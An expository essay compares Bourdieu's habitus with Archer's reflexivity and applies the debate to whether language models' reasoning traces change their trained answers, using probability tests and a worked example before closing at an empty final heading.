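# Reflexivity, Habitus and Whether Language Models' Reasoning Traces Are Deliberation

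## Habitus, reflexivity and reasoning traces

In sociology, habitus and reflexivity are rival explanations of why people act as they do. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, in *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1977), attributed most conduct to habitus, the lasting tendencies that people acquire from the conditions they grew up in and that produce fitting behaviour with little or no conscious planning. The British sociologist Margaret Archer, in *Making our Way through the World* (2007), gave the central role to reflexivity, arguing that people talk their circumstances over with themselves and that their conclusions shape what they do. Bourdieu allowed, however, that conscious calculation can take over in a crisis, and Archer granted that a skill such as driving can run on "auto-pilot" until an emergency.

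A similar question has come up about language models. Developers train many of them to write out a reasoning trace before they answer, and training also gives these models tendencies to respond in particular ways. The trace might change the answer those tendencies would otherwise have produced. Or it might be another trained behavior that leaves the answer unchanged.

The debate between Bourdieu and Archer applies to language models because it concerns acquired tendencies and the talk that comes between a situation and an act. Researchers can remove a model's reasoning trace and rerun the same situation as often as they like, which they can't do with a person's inner talk. The debate applies only partly, since Bourdieu was describing social conditions that become part of a living body, and Archer was describing people who care about things.

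### Dispositions and habitus

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. A glass wrapped in packing material is a problem for this analysis, because it would not break if struck but seems as fragile as before. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's disposition. A mask leaves the disposition in place, unlike a device that removes it at the moment of testing, such as one that makes a live wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. Some philosophers instead say that the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing.

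Bourdieu defined habitus as a system of "durable, transposable dispositions". The material conditions of a social class, for instance, produce these dispositions, which in turn produce perceptions, preferences and actions that tend to reproduce the conditions. The dispositions are durable in that they outlast the experiences that formed them, though Loïc Wacquant (2016), in *A concise genealogy and anatomy of habitus*, adds that migration or specialised training can erode them. They are transposable in that a person carries them from one area of life to another, so a shared upbringing shows in people's music, food, marriages and politics. Bourdieu chose the term "habitus" partly to avoid the sense of habit as a fixed routine. Craig Calhoun (2011), in the introductory chapter *Pierre Bourdieu*, illustrates the difference with a basketball player who has shot a million free throws. The player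 has acquired a sense of when to shoot, and improvises each move without consulting a rule.

A clerk who catches the same train to work every morning does not plan the trip. She knows where to stand on the platform and whom to greet, and if the train pulls in on the other side, she adjusts without thinking. Bourdieu attributes this kind of skill to habitus, which on his account also shapes which jobs she ever thought of applying for. People judge what is reasonable for them through sayings such as his example, "that's not for the likes of us". They absorb these judgements from experience of their real chances, and so rule out the least likely options without examining them. The clerk may also weigh her chances deliberately. Bourdieu accepted that such calculation can accompany the responses of habitus, but he thought it carried out, half-consciously, an estimate that habitus makes in a different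 way.

### Reflexivity

Archer defines reflexivity as the regular use of an ordinary mental ability to consider oneself in relation to one's social circumstances, and those circumstances in relation to oneself. People use this ability through what she calls the internal conversation, in which they silently ask themselves questions and answer them. Much inner talk is not fully reflexive. Someone assembling a flat-pack wardrobe who asks herself what comes next and then checks the instructions is only weakly reflexive, because she doesn't work through the question in relation to herself. Full reflexivity involves concerns, the things a person cares about most. People advance their concerns through projects, which are deliberate courses of action, and they revise these projects when circumstances help or hinder.

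For Archer, a journey to work such as the clerk's train ride is a project that has become taken-for-granted practice, and a rail strike turns it back into "a serious reflexive project". The clerk now asks herself whether she has to be in the office, who could drive her, what she would owe them, and perhaps whether she wants to get round a strike she supports. Another clerk with the same upbringing and employer may decide differently. Archer takes such variation as a reason to think that social position alone does not explain action.

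A follower of Bourdieu would point out that, on the same morning, the clerk never thought of taking a taxi or ringing the director for a lift. On this view, she did hold a conversation with herself, but her habitus had already narrowed the options she considered. Archer, who interviewed people about their inner talk, replies that the world now changes too fast for anyone to get by on tacit routines.

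### How a reasoning model answers

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The system draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the model writes. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of working before its answer. This working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) name two main ways to train a reasoning model: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts are rewarded, typically when a checker finds the answer correct.

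Write x for the prompt, z for a trace and a for the action, which may be an answer, a choice or a command to another program. The model samples a trace with probability p(z|x). It then samples an action, with the prompt and the trace both in its input, with probability p(a|x,z). Many different traces could precede the same action, so the total probability of the action is a sum over all of them:

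p(a|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(a|x,z)

The same weights determine every term in the sum, which Zhou and colleagues indicate by using one symbol for the weights in both factors. They distinguish the sum from the "non-thinking probability", their term for the probability of the answer when no trace precedes it. That quantity, written p₀(a|x) here, serves as the measure of a model's trained disposition. There are far too many possible traces to compute the sum exactly, but an experimenter can estimate it by sampling traces and counting how often each action follows.

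The formula predates current reasoning models. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) used the same sum over written rationales, but simplified it by using a fixed rule, rather than the model's weights, to get the answer from the rationale. In a reasoning model, the weights affect this last step, so the action can depend heavily on the prompt and hardly at all on the trace. The trace may then be post-hoc reasoning, which justifies an answer that was already fixed instead of producing it.

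Bourdieu's description of fluent speech fits the way a model generates a reasoning trace rather well. He says that a practised speaker's words trigger further words, so that the talk runs on "like a train bringing along its own rails". A model likewise adds each token of a trace to the text from which it computes the next token, and eventually the action.

### Difference, opposition and origin

A trace overrides a disposition if it makes the model act differently than it would have without the trace. People who argue about whether this happens are often asking different questions, each with its own test.

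The difference test checks whether the action would change if the trace did. Experimenters keep the prompt x fixed, replace the trace z with another trace z′, and compare p(a|x,z) with p(a|x,z′). They can edit the trace or paste in a new one because the model computes the action's probabilities from the text in its context, regardless of who wrote it. If no relevant edit changes the action, the content of the trace had no effect on it.

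The opposition test compares p(a|x) with p₀(a|x) to check whether the trace moves the action away from what the model does without one. A trace can have a large effect and still push towards the action the model already favoured. The test's baseline is a weakness, because a model trained mostly with traces may give odd answers without them, and odd answers are poor evidence of a settled tendency.

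The origin test is to ask whether this way of reasoning is itself a product of training. For a reasoning model, the broad answer is plainly yes, because developers trained it to write traces. It is more useful to ask whether training rewarded this particular consideration in this sort of case, or instilled a general way of working from which the consideration emerged here for the first time. Answering that requires evidence about the training itself, because neither the formula nor a comparison of answers can settle it. A version of the problem arises for people too. Daniel Chernilo (2017), in *Reflexivity*, a chapter on Archer's work, notes that she treats reflexivity as prior to social structure and relatively autonomous from it. He finds it unclear how reflexivity could stay immune from class upbringing or from a person's successes and failures.

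### A worked example

Suppose that a travel assistant, built on a reasoning model, receives a question about tomorrow's journey to work, and that a notice of a rail strike sits somewhere in the accompanying text. Let A be the action of recommending the usual train. When the model answers at once, it does A 80% of the time. When it writes a trace first, 60% of its traces bring up the strike, and after those traces A falls to 10%. The other 40% of traces leave A at 80%. The total is then

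p(A|x) = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.06 + 0.32 = 0.38

Exchanging a trace that mentions the strike for one that does not moves A by 70 percentage points, so the example passes the difference test. It passes the opposition test as well, since A has dropped from 80% to 38%. The traces have overridden a trained disposition. With other numbers the two tests come apart:

| Case | A with no trace | A after traces that mention the strike (60%) | A after other traces (40%) | A overall with traces | Difference | Opposition |
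|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 80% | 10% | 80% | 38% | yes | yes |
| Idle traces | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | no | no |
| Traces that cancel out | 80% | 70% | 95% | 80% | yes | no |
| Any trace will do | 80% | 38% | 38% | 38% | no | yes |

A researcher who compared only the totals would misread two cases. If the effects of different kinds of trace cancel out, the totals match and the traces seem to do nothing, although each kind shifts the action. If every trace shifts the action equally, the totals look exactly like those of the override, even though mentioning the strike has no effect. The extra text may merely give the model more computation before it answers. If the content of the reasoning drives the override, the totals must differ and mentioning the strike must change the action.

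The table does not show why 60% of traces mention the strike, but training may be part of the explanation. Suppose that training rewards the model whenever it does not send the traveller to a closed station. The model avoids A in 62% of runs, and traces that mention the strike account for 54 of those 62 points (0.6 × 0.9). These traces are therefore 60% of all traces but about 87% of the rewarded ones. The training method of Zhou and colleagues similarly re-weights traces by their chance of leading to a correct answer, and repeated rounds of it would raise the 60%. Training would then be a large part of why the model so often produces the reasoning that overrides its old tendency.

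Every probability in the sum is a disposition. The 60% is the model's tendency to bring up the strike, given the prompt. The 10% is its tendency to recommend the train once it has mentioned the strike, and the 80% is its tendency to do so when it has not. The model still has the disposition that the traces overrode, because its weights did not change while it was writing. The same prompt without a trace brings back the 80%. In that respect a trace is like the packing round the glass, which leaves the glass fragile, rather than the gadget on the wire, which changes the wire itself.

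But the model writes its own trace, whereas a glass is packed by someone else. Philosophers disagree over whether something inside an object can mask that object's dispositions. Those who say it cannot would say the model has a different disposition, to recommend the train 38% of the time when it writes a trace first, which fits the numbers as well as masking does.

"Overrides" and "is dispositional" are therefore compatible, and no experiment can decide between them. A follower of Bourdieu can accept every figure in the example. Wacquant stresses that habitus needs an external trigger and produces different conduct in different situations, and a trace that mentions a strike can count as another situation, one the model wrote for itself. Even a consideration that training had never rewarded would fit, because habitus produces improvisations as well as routines. Archer's side can also accept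 the figures and still doubt that they show reflexivity. Reflexivity in her sense requires someone to set a fact about trains, such as the strike, against concerns of their own, and a model could pass the difference and opposition tests using only the flat-pack sort of inner talk.

Experiments can address a narrower dispute. For a given model and kind of task, researchers can measure how much the model's action depends on the content of its trace, and how far that action departs from the answer the model gives without a trace. They can also vary the training and test whether the considerations behind that departure change with what the training rewarded.

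## Archer's interviews and her case against habitus

For *Structure, Agency and the Internal Conversation* (2003), Archer built her account of reflexivity from in-depth interviews with twenty people about their inner talk. Philosophers and psychologists had mostly assumed that such talk works the same way in everyone. In *Investigating internal conversations* (2014), a chapter of that book which the publisher later put online, she complains that the American pragmatists gave few examples of inner dialogue because they expected readers to supply their own. Experimental psychologists gave all their subjects the same laboratory task, which also hides differences between people.

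Archer asked interviewees about activities such as mulling over a problem, reliving past events and imagining future ones, and she also took down their life and work histories. She recounts that some bristled at the phrase "talking to oneself", or agreed warily and added "But I'm not daft." They were much readier to agree that they silently mulled things over.

In *The Internal Conversation* (2016), the archived description of her next project, Archer called her first study exploratory and said that twenty people were too few to establish what she needed to know. For *Making our Way through the World* (2007), she studied a much larger group and devised a questionnaire, the Internal Conversation Indicator (ICONI), to identify the kind of inner talk each person mainly uses. She then compared the results with the occupations people had sought, kept or quit.

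### Four modes of reflexivity

In her first interviews, Archer found four kinds of inner talk, which she calls modes of reflexivity. A person can use more than one, so she classifies people by their dominant mode.

Communicative reflexives start a conversation with themselves but need other people to confirm and complete it before they act. In the chapter *Communicative reflexives* (2014), Archer calls this pattern "thought and talk". It suits people who live among those they have long known. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2013) quotes Archer's description of a school-leaver choosing a first job, who shares her half-formed thoughts with people like herself, who finish them for her. In one case from Archer's second study, a communicative reflexive planned a career in nursing but compromised after their parents discouraged it.

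Autonomous reflexives complete their internal conversations alone and go straight to action. Archer's case history for this mode includes an adoptive or foster home, a false start at work, and then self-employment and upward social mobility.

Meta-reflexives also question their internal conversation, asking why they reached a conclusion. They are critical of society and of the chances of acting effectively in it. Archer's example is someone who became disenchanted with a career in education and moved to the third sector (charities and other voluntary bodies).

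Fractured reflexives cannot get from inner talk to a course of action. They keep returning to the same thoughts and become more distressed. Some were once able to turn inner talk into action but lost the ability when their circumstances changed. Archer (2003), in *Fractured reflexives*, compares these "displaced persons" to someone who has learned French and then finds himself among people who speak only German.

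In the second study, people's modes of reflexivity were associated with their childhoods and careers. Communicative reflexives tended to come from stable surroundings and to stay at the social level where they began, sometimes turning down chances to rise. Autonomous reflexives had more often broken with their early surroundings, and they tended to move up. Meta-reflexives had often experienced a mismatch between their upbringing and their circumstances. They changed direction more than once, and would move sideways or down when a job didn't meet their ideals.

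### From circumstances to projects

Sociologists often say that society conditions what people do, and Archer wanted to explain how. Suppose the clerk who takes the train to work hears that her employer is opening an office in another city, with better-paid jobs for staff who move.

The clerk did not choose her pay, her qualifications or the high rents in the new city, and together these make some courses of action easy and others difficult. Archer (2011), in *Habitus, reflexividade e realismo*, the Portuguese version of an article on routine and reflexivity, argues that circumstances constrain people only when they hinder something those people want to do. The high rents therefore constrain the clerk only if she wants to live in the city.

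Archer thinks that what people want depends on their concerns. They work out how to rank the things they care about, and she calls those at the top their ultimate concerns. In her view, nobody can have an ultimate concern and do nothing about it.

The clerk then considers her concerns and her circumstances together. If she cares most about her career, the new office is an opportunity, and she asks herself whether she can afford the rent. The same office is closer to a threat if she cares most about her father, who needs help every day. She may be wrong about the rent or about her father. Archer allows for this, saying that people always deliberate fallibly and "under their own descriptions".

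The clerk then settles on a project, which may be to take the job, turn it down, or try to get round the obstacle by asking to do the new work from her current desk.

Archer describes all this as an interaction between two kinds of causal power. Some powers work automatically, as when water holds up a log or high rents make moving expensive whatever anyone thinks of them. Others belong to people, who can choose not to use them, as when someone able to lift a box decides not to. She argues that sociologists who ignore this difference can say what people in a given position usually do, but not why.

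### What the interviews can establish

Interviews are good evidence that people talk to themselves and do so in different ways, but weaker evidence that this talk determines what they do. The clerk might turn down the promotion after weighing her father's needs. Or she might turn it down because managing people never seemed like something for a person like her, and afterwards tell herself it was because of her father. Ten years later, she would probably give an interviewer the same account in either case.

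Carrigan (2012), in *Internal conversations and natural language use*, asks how a researcher could learn about inner talk from interviews. He suspected that this was a pseudo-problem, because participants in his own interviews kept reporting such talk unprompted. Their reports are some evidence that the talk took place, but not of what would have happened without it. In *The Archers* (2005), the reviewer of Archer's 2003 book thinks that she neglects how people make their lives coherent by narrating them. This is a further difficulty for interviews, because asking people about their lives and work invites such narration.

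The link between modes and careers is better evidence, particularly because ICONI measures mode independently of career. Family background could still explain both. Carrigan (2013), in *The Reflexive Imperative and Autonomous Reflexivity*, notes that the autonomous reflexives in a later study by Archer came from families that had moved around much more than others. A mobile childhood might teach people to think things through alone and also make it easier for them to leave town, even if their way of thinking had no effect on whether they left. To rule this out, Archer would need to compare many people who share a background but differ in mode.

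Experimenters can better test whether deliberation affects outcomes by changing how much people deliberate. Archer cites one such study, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler's *Thinking Too Much* (1991), as an example of psychologists' hostility to rumination. Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams, and asked some of them to analyse their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it. Those students' ratings agreed less with experts' ratings than the other students' did. The result challenges the view that reflection improves choices, but it supports Archer's claim that deliberation has effects, because deliberating changed the ratings. The study doesn't show whether deliberation would also change decisions about a career or a marriage, and researchers cannot randomly assign people an ultimate concern.

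### The missing step

Archer objects to habitus mainly because it leaves out deliberation. Bourdieu grants that people make choices, but says they do not choose the principles behind those choices. As Archer reads him, people act from practical sense, a feel for the game that leaves them no room to attend to it, so they cannot usefully ask themselves why they act as they do. She uses people's deliberations to explain why those in similar positions differ.

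Variation within a class does not by itself prove Archer right. Bourdieu wrote in *Outline of a Theory of Practice* that no two members of a class can have had the same experiences in the same order, though they are more likely than outsiders to have met the same situations. Habitus alone could therefore explain why two clerks of the same class differ. Archer, however, attributes to him the view that members of a class share identical histories, which would leave their differences unexplained. She needs cases in which someone thinks and then acts against their own dispositions.

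Archer takes her model of how that would happen from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared inner dialogue to a courtroom in which an advocate of change argues against the person's ingrained dispositions. She also has at least one everyday example. Bourdieu held that people cannot deliberately transform the dispositions they carry in their bodies, such as a way of standing or speaking. Archer answers that people used to take elocution lessons, and that some still change their accents on purpose. A follower of Bourdieu might fairly ask why those people came to be ashamed of their accents, but they did still change them.

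Akram and Hogan (2015), in *On reflexivity and the conduct of the self in everyday life*, accept that people deliberate but object that Archer all but equates agency with deliberation, when agency also includes habit, reaction and the avoidance of trouble. They point to what psychologists call self-schemas, people's settled pictures of themselves as clever or overweight, for example, which affect what they notice and remember. On this view, the clerk's habitus has already shaped her picture of herself before she weighs the promotion. The objection doesn't rule out Archer's missing step, but it means the step explains less than she wants it to.

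### Person and position

Archer also accuses Bourdieu of "central conflation", her term for treating people and social structures as so intertwined that nobody can study how one affects the other. She insists that they are different kinds of thing with different properties, such as centralisation in an education system and emotions in a person. They also differ in timing, because a structure has to exist before anyone can change it. Bourdieu describes habitus as the internalisation of what is external, and Archer thinks this removes the distance people need to examine and judge their circumstances.

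Dave Elder-Vass, a social theorist who wants to keep both habitus and reflexivity, partly agrees. He thinks Bourdieu confused social structures with their effects on people's minds, but that sociologists can correct this mistake and keep habitus. Archer, who rejects every attempt to merge the two concepts, replies that the mistake is too fundamental to correct, because Bourdieu meant his whole theory to overcome the division between subjective and objective.

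Because Archer keeps the person so distinct, she has difficulty explaining where concerns come from. In *Ultimate concerns in late modernity*, David Farrugia and Dan Woodman (2015) argue that she cannot explain this because she rejects any part of the self that comes before reflection. If the clerk put her father above her career by deliberating, she must have weighed them by something she already cared about, and Archer would then have to explain where that concern came from. Farrugia and Woodman explain the origin of concerns with habitus and with illusio, Bourdieu's term for a person's investment in a social game and its stakes. A child who grows up among people who admire lawyers may feel that becoming one is worth years of effort, long before she weighs it against anything else.

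Archer says that people's social nature is present in their inner lives, and she denies that inner conversation belongs to an isolated individual who views society as something external. She traces people's concerns partly to society and partly to other sources. People care about their physical well-being because they live in nature, about doing things skilfully because they have to handle objects, and about their self-worth because they live with others.

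That may explain why everyone has concerns of these kinds, but not why one clerk puts her career first and another puts her father first. Farrugia and Woodman have the better argument on this question. But a concern that comes entirely from someone's upbringing can still affect what she does, for example by leading her to refuse a job that the rest of her upbringing had prepared her to take.

### Stable societies and new situations

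Archer's other claims are historical. She argues that habitus works only in stable, well-integrated societies. Bourdieu developed his idea of practical sense alongside detailed studies of the Kabyle, a Berber people of Algeria. He wrote that the practices habitus produces work only to the extent that the structures around them resemble those that formed them. Archer concedes that Bourdieu may have been more or less right about his own period. Carrigan (2015), in *Reframing Margaret Archer's critique of habitus*, suspects that the dispute is much more about social change than about what goes on inside people.

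Archer calls a society that hardly changes morphostatic, and one in which change leads to further change morphogenetic. People in a morphostatic society can learn most of what they need by imitation. They still need some reflexivity to monitor their own performance and to cope when general expectations do not fit a particular case, but they lack the ideas and organisations from which they might form a new view of themselves.

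Archer dates the decisive shift to the 1980s, when multinational production combined with information technology. Since then, she argues, novelty has left habit unable to guide people. Inherited guidelines mislead them, and new ones don't have time to form. The people rewarded are those who connect pieces of knowledge that nobody had put together before. She adds in *Routine, reflexivity, and realism* that even people who want to live as their parents did now have to work out how.

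Her own studies cannot test very well whether reflexivity has grown, because that would require comparable interviews from an earlier period. For *The Reflexive Imperative in Late Modernity* (2012), the third book in the series, she studied the students who began a sociology degree in 2003, when she was giving the compulsory first-year lectures. They filled in ICONI in the lecture hall (Archer 2012, *Methodological appendix*). New undergraduates have usually just left home and have careers to choose, so they might well look highly reflexive in any decade.

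Other sociologists doubt that routine has lost its influence. Andrew Sayer, whom Archer quotes, says that most children still have a family home, dull days at school and daily reminders of their class and gender. Akram and Hogan add that people couldn't get through the day if they had to relearn how to read or tie their shoes, and that relying on such skills gives them confidence. They also cite the theorist Lois McNay's observation that women have entered paid work in large numbers but still carry the burden of emotional labour.

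Archer can account for tying shoelaces because she accepts that some actions are habitual. In her account, swimming and walking depend on the body's dealings with nature, and people need almost no reflexivity to learn them. Tennis and driving, which involve handling objects, need a moderate amount. A tennis player has no time to plan her return of a serve, but she can decide to practise her backhand. Dealings with other people need the most reflexivity. Akram and Hogan therefore go too far when they write that Archer denies the routine aspects of social life. Emotional labour is harder for her to explain, because it involves dealings with other people, where she expects reflexivity to matter most, yet the old division of work has lasted there after women's circumstances changed.

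Farrugia and Woodman raise a different doubt about the new conditions, arguing that contemporary society prizes reflexivity but denies many groups the means to exercise it successfully. They attribute fractured reflexivity to the effect of this inequality on people's habitus and investments. If they are right, more novelty does not necessarily give people more control over their lives.

Akram and Hogan also argue that people avoid rethinking their lives because they have too much to lose. Hogan had studied people who lose their hearing as adults. They may try to pass as hearing, or blame misunderstandings on personal conflict, to keep their place among family, friends and colleagues. Hearing loss is an example of what Akram and Hogan call a breach, in which something a person took for granted stops working. They think reflexivity is strongest at such times. Even then, most of the people Hogan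 studied tried to restore their old identity rather than remake it.

Archer can explain some of this. A woman who considers telling her colleagues that she is going deaf, and decides the risk is too great, has deliberated. Archer expects many people to give up a project when they meet a serious constraint. But a woman who decides that her colleagues have become unfriendly has never considered whether to tell them. Archer's account fits only the first woman, even though both may behave the same way at work.

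People in the second position may need someone else to start them off. In the consciousness-raising meetings of the women's movement, each woman spoke in turn on a set question, such as whether she would rather have a boy or a girl. Hogan similarly asked deaf people what was the worst thing about being deaf. Akram and Hogan take the meetings to show that women were often unaware of their own subjugation and had to recognise it before they could act. The meetings also look much like Archer's communicative mode, in which people begin a thought alone and finish it with others, although in the meetings the group started the thought.

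## Bourdieu on crisis: when habitus no longer fits

Akram and Hogan's idea that people reflect most when something they took for granted stops working is similar to Bourdieu's. When the conditions that formed a habitus change quickly, people go on perceiving and acting as before, at least for a time. Bourdieu calls this lag hysteresis, a term from physics that describes, for example, how iron stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. He also called it the Don Quixote effect, after the gentleman who lives by the code of chivalry in a country that no longer has knights.

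Bourdieu first described this mismatch in fieldwork around 1960, in Algeria and in Béarn, the part of south-western France where he grew up. Wacquant points out that Bourdieu took up the word "habitus" in these studies to describe people whose abilities did not match what a new society required of them. The concept began as a way to explain upheaval, although critics often treat it as a theory of societies that never change.

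### Algerian workers and the farmers of Béarn

Algerian peasants had been losing land to colonists since the nineteenth century, and during the war of independence (1954–1962) the French army moved more than two million rural people into resettlement camps. Many peasants went to the towns to look for paid work. They knew how to set grain aside for a bad year, as earlier generations had, but in a wage economy they needed other skills, such as working out what a loan would cost. Bourdieu and the Algerian sociologist Abdelmalek Sayad called the resulting mixture of traditional and colonial ways of thinking a "cultural sabir", after a pidgin once common in Mediterranean ports. Wacquant summarizes their view as being that this mixture made the uprooted peasants misfits in both the village and the urban economy.

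Some Algerians did become more calculating. In *Outline of a Theory of Practice*, Bourdieu describes a Kabyle mason who finished a house, went home without eating the meal that custom required the owner to give him, and asked for its value in money. This caused a scandal because people saw the meal as a sign of goodwill, and he had put a price on it. But the mason had learned his trade in France and may have picked up the habit of pricing things there. If so, he had acquired a second set of dispositions rather than reasoned his way out of the first.

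Bourdieu also surveyed urban workers, and he reports in *Algeria 1960* that their ability to plan depended heavily on having a steady job. Men with permanent work and a regular wage budgeted, and their hopes for their children bore some relation to what they could afford. Street sellers and casual labourers, who did not know what they would earn the following week, lived from day to day and often had hopes far beyond their means. Bourdieu concluded that people need a minimum of security before they can plan at all. But a survey of this kind cannot rule out that men who already planned well were more likely to get the permanent jobs.

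Most of the farmers in Béarn could not adapt to the change in what local women valued. By custom a farm passed to one heir, usually the eldest son, and families had long considered the heir a good match. By the time of Bourdieu's study, women had taken up urban values from school and the mass media more readily than men, and many heirs stayed single. In *The Peasant and His Body*, he describes a Christmas dance where farmers aged about thirty stood at the edge of the floor in unfashionable dark suits and watched. Farm work had given them a slow, heavy walk, and the women had learned to notice how a man moved and dressed.

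These men were painfully aware of their situation. Bourdieu says that the farmer came to see his own body as townspeople saw it, and that this made him shyer and clumsier. He was being reflexive in Archer's sense, but noticing the misfit did not lead him to a new course of action, and in that respect he resembles her fractured reflexives. Bourdieu did not study the farmers' inner talk as Archer would have, so he could have missed men who thought seriously about leaving and decided that they owed it to their parents to keep the farm.

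### The crisis passage

Bourdieu acknowledged more than once that conscious reasoning can replace habitus. In an aside in *In Other Words* (1990), he writes that habitus produces people's conduct more often than anything else does, but that in a crisis other principles may take its place, "such as rational and conscious computation". *The Two Stories of the Habitus/Structure Relation and the Riddle of Reflexivity* (Bouzanis and Kemp, 2019) quotes the passage at length.

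Critics usually cite the version of Bourdieu's account of crisis in *An Invitation to Reflexive Sociology* (1992), by Bourdieu and Wacquant. Bourdieu says there that when a crisis has "brutally disrupted" the usual adjustment between people's dispositions and their circumstances, rational choice may take over, at least among those who are "in a position to be rational".

Bourdieu uses "crisis" to mean a break in the fit between dispositions and circumstances. Not every difficult or unfamiliar moment is a crisis in this sense, and he expects habitus to cope with much that is new. *Hybridizing Habitus and Reflexivity* (Adams, 2006) gives examples of crises, including suddenly losing one's job or having to leave home for a detention centre.

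Bourdieu says only that rational choice *may* take over when habitus no longer fits. In *Habitus and Reflexivity*, the sociologist Mouzelis (2007) summarises this more strongly, writing that the Don Quixote effect obliges people to become more reflexive and calculating. Don Quixote himself, who charges at the windmills, becomes neither, and in *Pascalian Meditations* (1997) Bourdieu expects many people to behave rather like him. He writes that habitus can "misfire", that those best adapted to the old order often have the most trouble with the new one, and that trying to keep up their old ways can make their failure worse. His examples include the heirs of Béarn.

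The restriction to people in a position to be rational makes most sense in light of the Algerian survey, where a regular wage put workers in that position and casual labour did not. But a crisis often destroys the security people need to plan, so those it hits hardest may be the least able to reason their way through it. The restriction also makes the claim hard to test, because Bourdieu can always reply that people who failed to deliberate in a crisis were not in a position to do so. His claim is informative only if researchers specify in advance what that position requires, such as a steady job or some savings.

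### Tennis players and sociologists

*Pascalian Meditations* also describes a more modest kind of reflection. A tennis player who has just missed a shot repeats the movement to see how it differed from the one she should have made. She thinks partly with her arm, and her attention stays on the stroke. She does not ask whether she should be playing tennis, or why winning matters to her. A small hitch is enough to prompt this practical reflection, which repairs a skill. But Bourdieu allows that in a crisis, calculation may replace the skill altogether.

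Bourdieu often uses "reflexivity" to mean a method for social scientists. He wants sociologists to study their own profession with the concepts they apply to everyone else, for example by asking how a scholar's university post affects which theories that scholar finds attractive. Bouzanis and Kemp call this epistemic reflexivity. It is a collective task and does not depend on a crisis. Bourdieu hoped that with practice it would become a "reflexivity reflex", something sociologists did routinely before starting research.

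Some commentators have used these writings to argue that Bourdieu gave ordinary people a capacity for reflection as well. Bouzanis and Kemp reply, correctly, that a method for examining a profession is not an account of how people examine their own lives. They add that his theory does not even explain how sociologists could follow the method, since it describes them, like everyone else, as seeing the world through a habitus that their position has formed. Bourdieu managed to study French academics, though he was one himself, but his own concepts do not explain very well how he did it.

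### How much Bourdieu concedes

Bouzanis and Kemp think that Bourdieu mentions conscious reasoning occasionally without connecting it to the rest of his theory. They find two accounts of habitus in his work. In one, past conditions shape people so closely that they act without reflecting, and only an outside shock can make them reflect, briefly. The crisis passage belongs to this account. In the other, habitus is inventive enough to deal with a mismatch, so people adjust as they go along and hysteresis passes without anyone having to reflect.

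Bouzanis and Kemp consider the two accounts incompatible, but habitus might adjust to a small mismatch and fail when the mismatch is large. A driver gets used to an unfamiliar hire car within minutes, but the same skill would be little help in flying a plane. How much change a habitus can adjust to would then be a question for research, as Mead suggests in *Bourdieu and conscious deliberation*. Bourdieu did not provide a measure. Mead finds him writing, within a few lines of one article, that the conditions in which people use a habitus must be identical to those in which they acquired it, and also that they need only be similar.

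Mead defends Bourdieu but rejects the idea that routine lasts until a crisis interrupts it. He blames this idea on some of Bourdieu's own examples, such as the passenger whose lift stops unexpectedly. The passenger notices immediately, but when universities turn out more graduates and a degree loses value, its holders may take years to realise, and in the meantime they can deny the change or find ways to compensate for it. Their responses also affect the outcome. Bourdieu thought the future of the French peasantry depended partly on whether peasants accepted a gloomy forecast of it as realistic.

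Mead thinks Bourdieu never meant habitus to exclude conscious thought. A novelist knows he is writing a novel, and presumably plans it, but he may be unaware of the conception of the novel that guides his choices. Likewise, people can be quite lucid about what they are doing, whether or not they are in a crisis, while judging their options by standards they acquired in the past. They can even choose against their dispositions. Mead says that on Bourdieu's theory this is improbable, and such people should drop out more often than those whose upbringing prepared them for the same position.

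Mead has good evidence for this reading, including Bourdieu's remark that some patchy form of consciousness always accompanies practice. If Mead is right, Bourdieu concedes very little in the crisis passage, because he had never denied that people deliberate. But Mead's reading leaves open whether consciousness or habit causes what people do, so unlike the crisis passage, it cannot predict when deliberation will change someone's action.

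Bourdieu concedes more in an earlier text quoted in the *Invitation*. He compares an area of social life to a game and says that the players' relation to it, "practical or reflective", may be the basis of the game's transformation. He does not confine this to a crisis, but he also does not explain there how a player who had absorbed the game so thoroughly could come to reflect on it.

### Reflection without a crisis

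Mouzelis agrees that people may reflect when their dispositions don't fit their position, but argues that they also reflect at other times. One of his examples is the English comedian Kenneth Williams, whose diaries Trevor Butt and Darren Langdridge studied. They found a deep conflict between Williams's homosexuality and a conservative outlook that led him to regard anything homosexual as "filth". Mouzelis takes both to be products of Williams's socialisation, and links the conflict between them to the intense self-examination in the diaries.

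Bourdieu could accept this case fairly easily. He wrote about divided habitus himself, and Wacquant cites his study of the painter Édouard Manet, whose innovations were driven by a tension between his conventional bourgeois side and his rebellious artistic one. A conflict between dispositions is also a failure of fit, although it isn't the one in the crisis passage. A single set of diaries is weak evidence that the conflict made Williams reflective, since people differ for other reasons in how much they examine themselves.

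Mouzelis's argument from everyday interaction is broader. A footballer may know his position and have a feel for the game, but he must also keep track of what particular team-mates and opponents are doing. According to Mouzelis, he can't do this without reflexivity. Mouzelis relies on the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who held that people continually keep account of what they and others are doing, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Much of the disagreement about cases like this is over what "reflexivity" means. Bourdieu would attribute the footballer's alertness to practical sense. It also falls well short of reflexivity in Archer's sense, because he can follow the play without thinking about himself.

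Chess is a better counterexample, though Mouzelis mentions it only in passing. It shows that conscious reasoning can matter even where habitus fits. Two experienced players in an ordinary game face no crisis, and their dispositions fit the game very well. They still work out moves and replies, and would probably play worse if they didn't. Bourdieu held that the most profitable strategies usually come from a well-fitted habitus, without calculation, which is more plausible for charm or good manners than for chess. One of his followers could answer that trained intuition picks out the few moves worth considering. But the player still has to choose among those moves, and calculation affects the choice. Mouzelis concludes that the amount of calculation varies from one social game to another and that only research can establish how much there is.

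### Hysteresis as a normal condition

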